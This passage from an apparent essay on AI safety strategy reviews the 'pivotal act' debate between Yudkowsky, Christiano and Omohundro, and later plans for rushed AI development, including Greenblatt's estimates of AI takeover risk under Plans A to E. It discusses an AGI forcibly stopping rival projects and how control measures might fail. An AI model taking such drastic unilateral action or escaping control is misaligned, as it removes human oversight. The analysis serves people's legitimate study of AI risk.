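The idea that a limited system could do enough has not clearly failed. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky still thought an AGI could in principle be superhuman at engineering proteins and tiny machines but worse than a person at psychological manipulation, because its makers had told it not to think much about manipulation. He had also come to think it more plausible that AI would be useful but not superintelligent for a while. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is consistent with that, although it doesn't show that a limited system could stop a rival project.

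Nobody has tested whether governments would tolerate a pivotal act, because nobody has been able to attempt one. Christiano stated the problem clearly in June 2022. Four years later, the US government issued an overnight order against Anthropic's models, which showed how quickly a state could act against a lab doing something far less threatening than a pivotal act.

### Technical difficulty, takeoff or competition?

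People who agree that the plans failed disagree about why. One way to compare their explanations is to ask what would have saved a careful project.

Yudkowsky thought the plans could not work without a way to align AGI. When someone asked him in the 2021 chat whether his outlook was grim mainly for technical or for social reasons, he replied, "Technical difficulties." He thought the first three groups to get AGI might all restrain themselves, but the fourth would not. He argued that even a handful of well-coordinated projects, or several major governments unwilling to risk nuclear war, couldn't stop someone else from building AGI between three months and two years later. To do that, the projects would have to align an AGI powerful enough to stop others, and he thought they couldn't manage it in time.

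The participant objected that this sounded like a huge coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but that Earth would never do that. He thought the problem was technical given any level of cooperation he could realistically imagine.

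This disagreement is partly about which facts to treat as fixed. In 2021 MIRI believed that governments would never stop AI development, so only better alignment methods could help. By 2023 it had come to believe that nobody could find those methods soon and that only governments could help. In the chat, Yudkowsky had doubted that frightening the public would achieve much. He said it might gain three months or two years, but officials might also conclude that their own country had to build AGI first.

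Others doubted that the technical problem was as hard as Yudkowsky thought. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, proposed never deploying a system without a mathematical proof that it would stay within safe limits. Computers could check such proofs with little computation, and special hardware could block any software that lacked one. Yudkowsky answered that current AI consists largely of enormous lists of numbers that nobody can interpret, and that a theorem about errors in multiplying those numbers wouldn't reveal whether the system was trying to harm anyone. Omohundro replied that engineers could still define some limits precisely, such as a rule that a robot butler must not leave the house. He also expected more precise methods to replace current ones. His proposal might work for systems with narrow jobs, but an AGI that had to stop rival projects would need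 far more freedom than the butler.

Christiano thought MIRI's failures were weak evidence that alignment was hopeless. Society had spent very little effort on the problem, and he expected MIRI would also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. He believed nobody yet knew how hard alignment was.

His main disagreement was about how AI would develop. He expected AI systems to contribute to research well before they could overpower people. They could speed up alignment work, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow. None of these contributions would have to be decisive. He called the idea of a pivotal act "misguided", and thought that worlds which survive don't have a plan of the kind Yudkowsky wanted. He did accept that AI might permanently disempower humanity, and that it could go from having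 a large impact to transforming the world within years or even months.

If Christiano is right, people could have reduced the danger without a careful project. He noted that Yudkowsky had expected AGI to come from a small group more than from a large industry. The race that followed supports Christiano on that point, but it doesn't show that AI will improve alignment research quickly enough. Christiano acknowledged that although people can learn a lot about alignment from experiments, companies can build valuable products without solving it, so nothing forces them to learn. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder".

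That brings his explanation closer to the third, which blames competition and the way people behaved. On this view, the careful project needed more restraint from everyone else. The best evidence is that DeepMind failed to secure independent oversight and OpenAI weakened its own promise, both for reasons unrelated to the mathematics of alignment.

Competition and conduct best explain why the long lead and much of the caution disappeared. They don't explain why MIRI stopped its main research, which produced too little even without a commercial deadline. More restraint would have given researchers more time, but there is no good evidence about how much they needed. Christiano's explanation is the most useful for future planning because acting on it doesn't require anyone to restore the lost lead.

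### Planning for less time and less goodwill

Planners gradually stopped assuming that a careful project would have plenty of time. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra examined what would happen if companies raced ahead with only ordinary safety efforts. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, considered what an imaginary company called Magma could do at short notice. His *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* assumes that the world prepares little and that companies need some safety mainly to sell their products. By January 2025, Shlegeris was planning for a rushed company where only ten people took the danger of misaligned AI seriously, and they had little influence over anyone else. That October, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, arranged scenarios by political will. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation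 and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, while in Plan C a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D has only a small team with little support from its company, and in Plan E almost nobody is working on safety. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 7 percent under Plan A, 45 percent under Plan D and 75 percent under Plan E. The one to two years that Yudkowsky had wanted for a careful project now appeared only in plans that needed a government's help. A 2026 guide to the AI Futures Project's research, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, is still written for a responsible company, but it assumes Plan C, where the company has only months.
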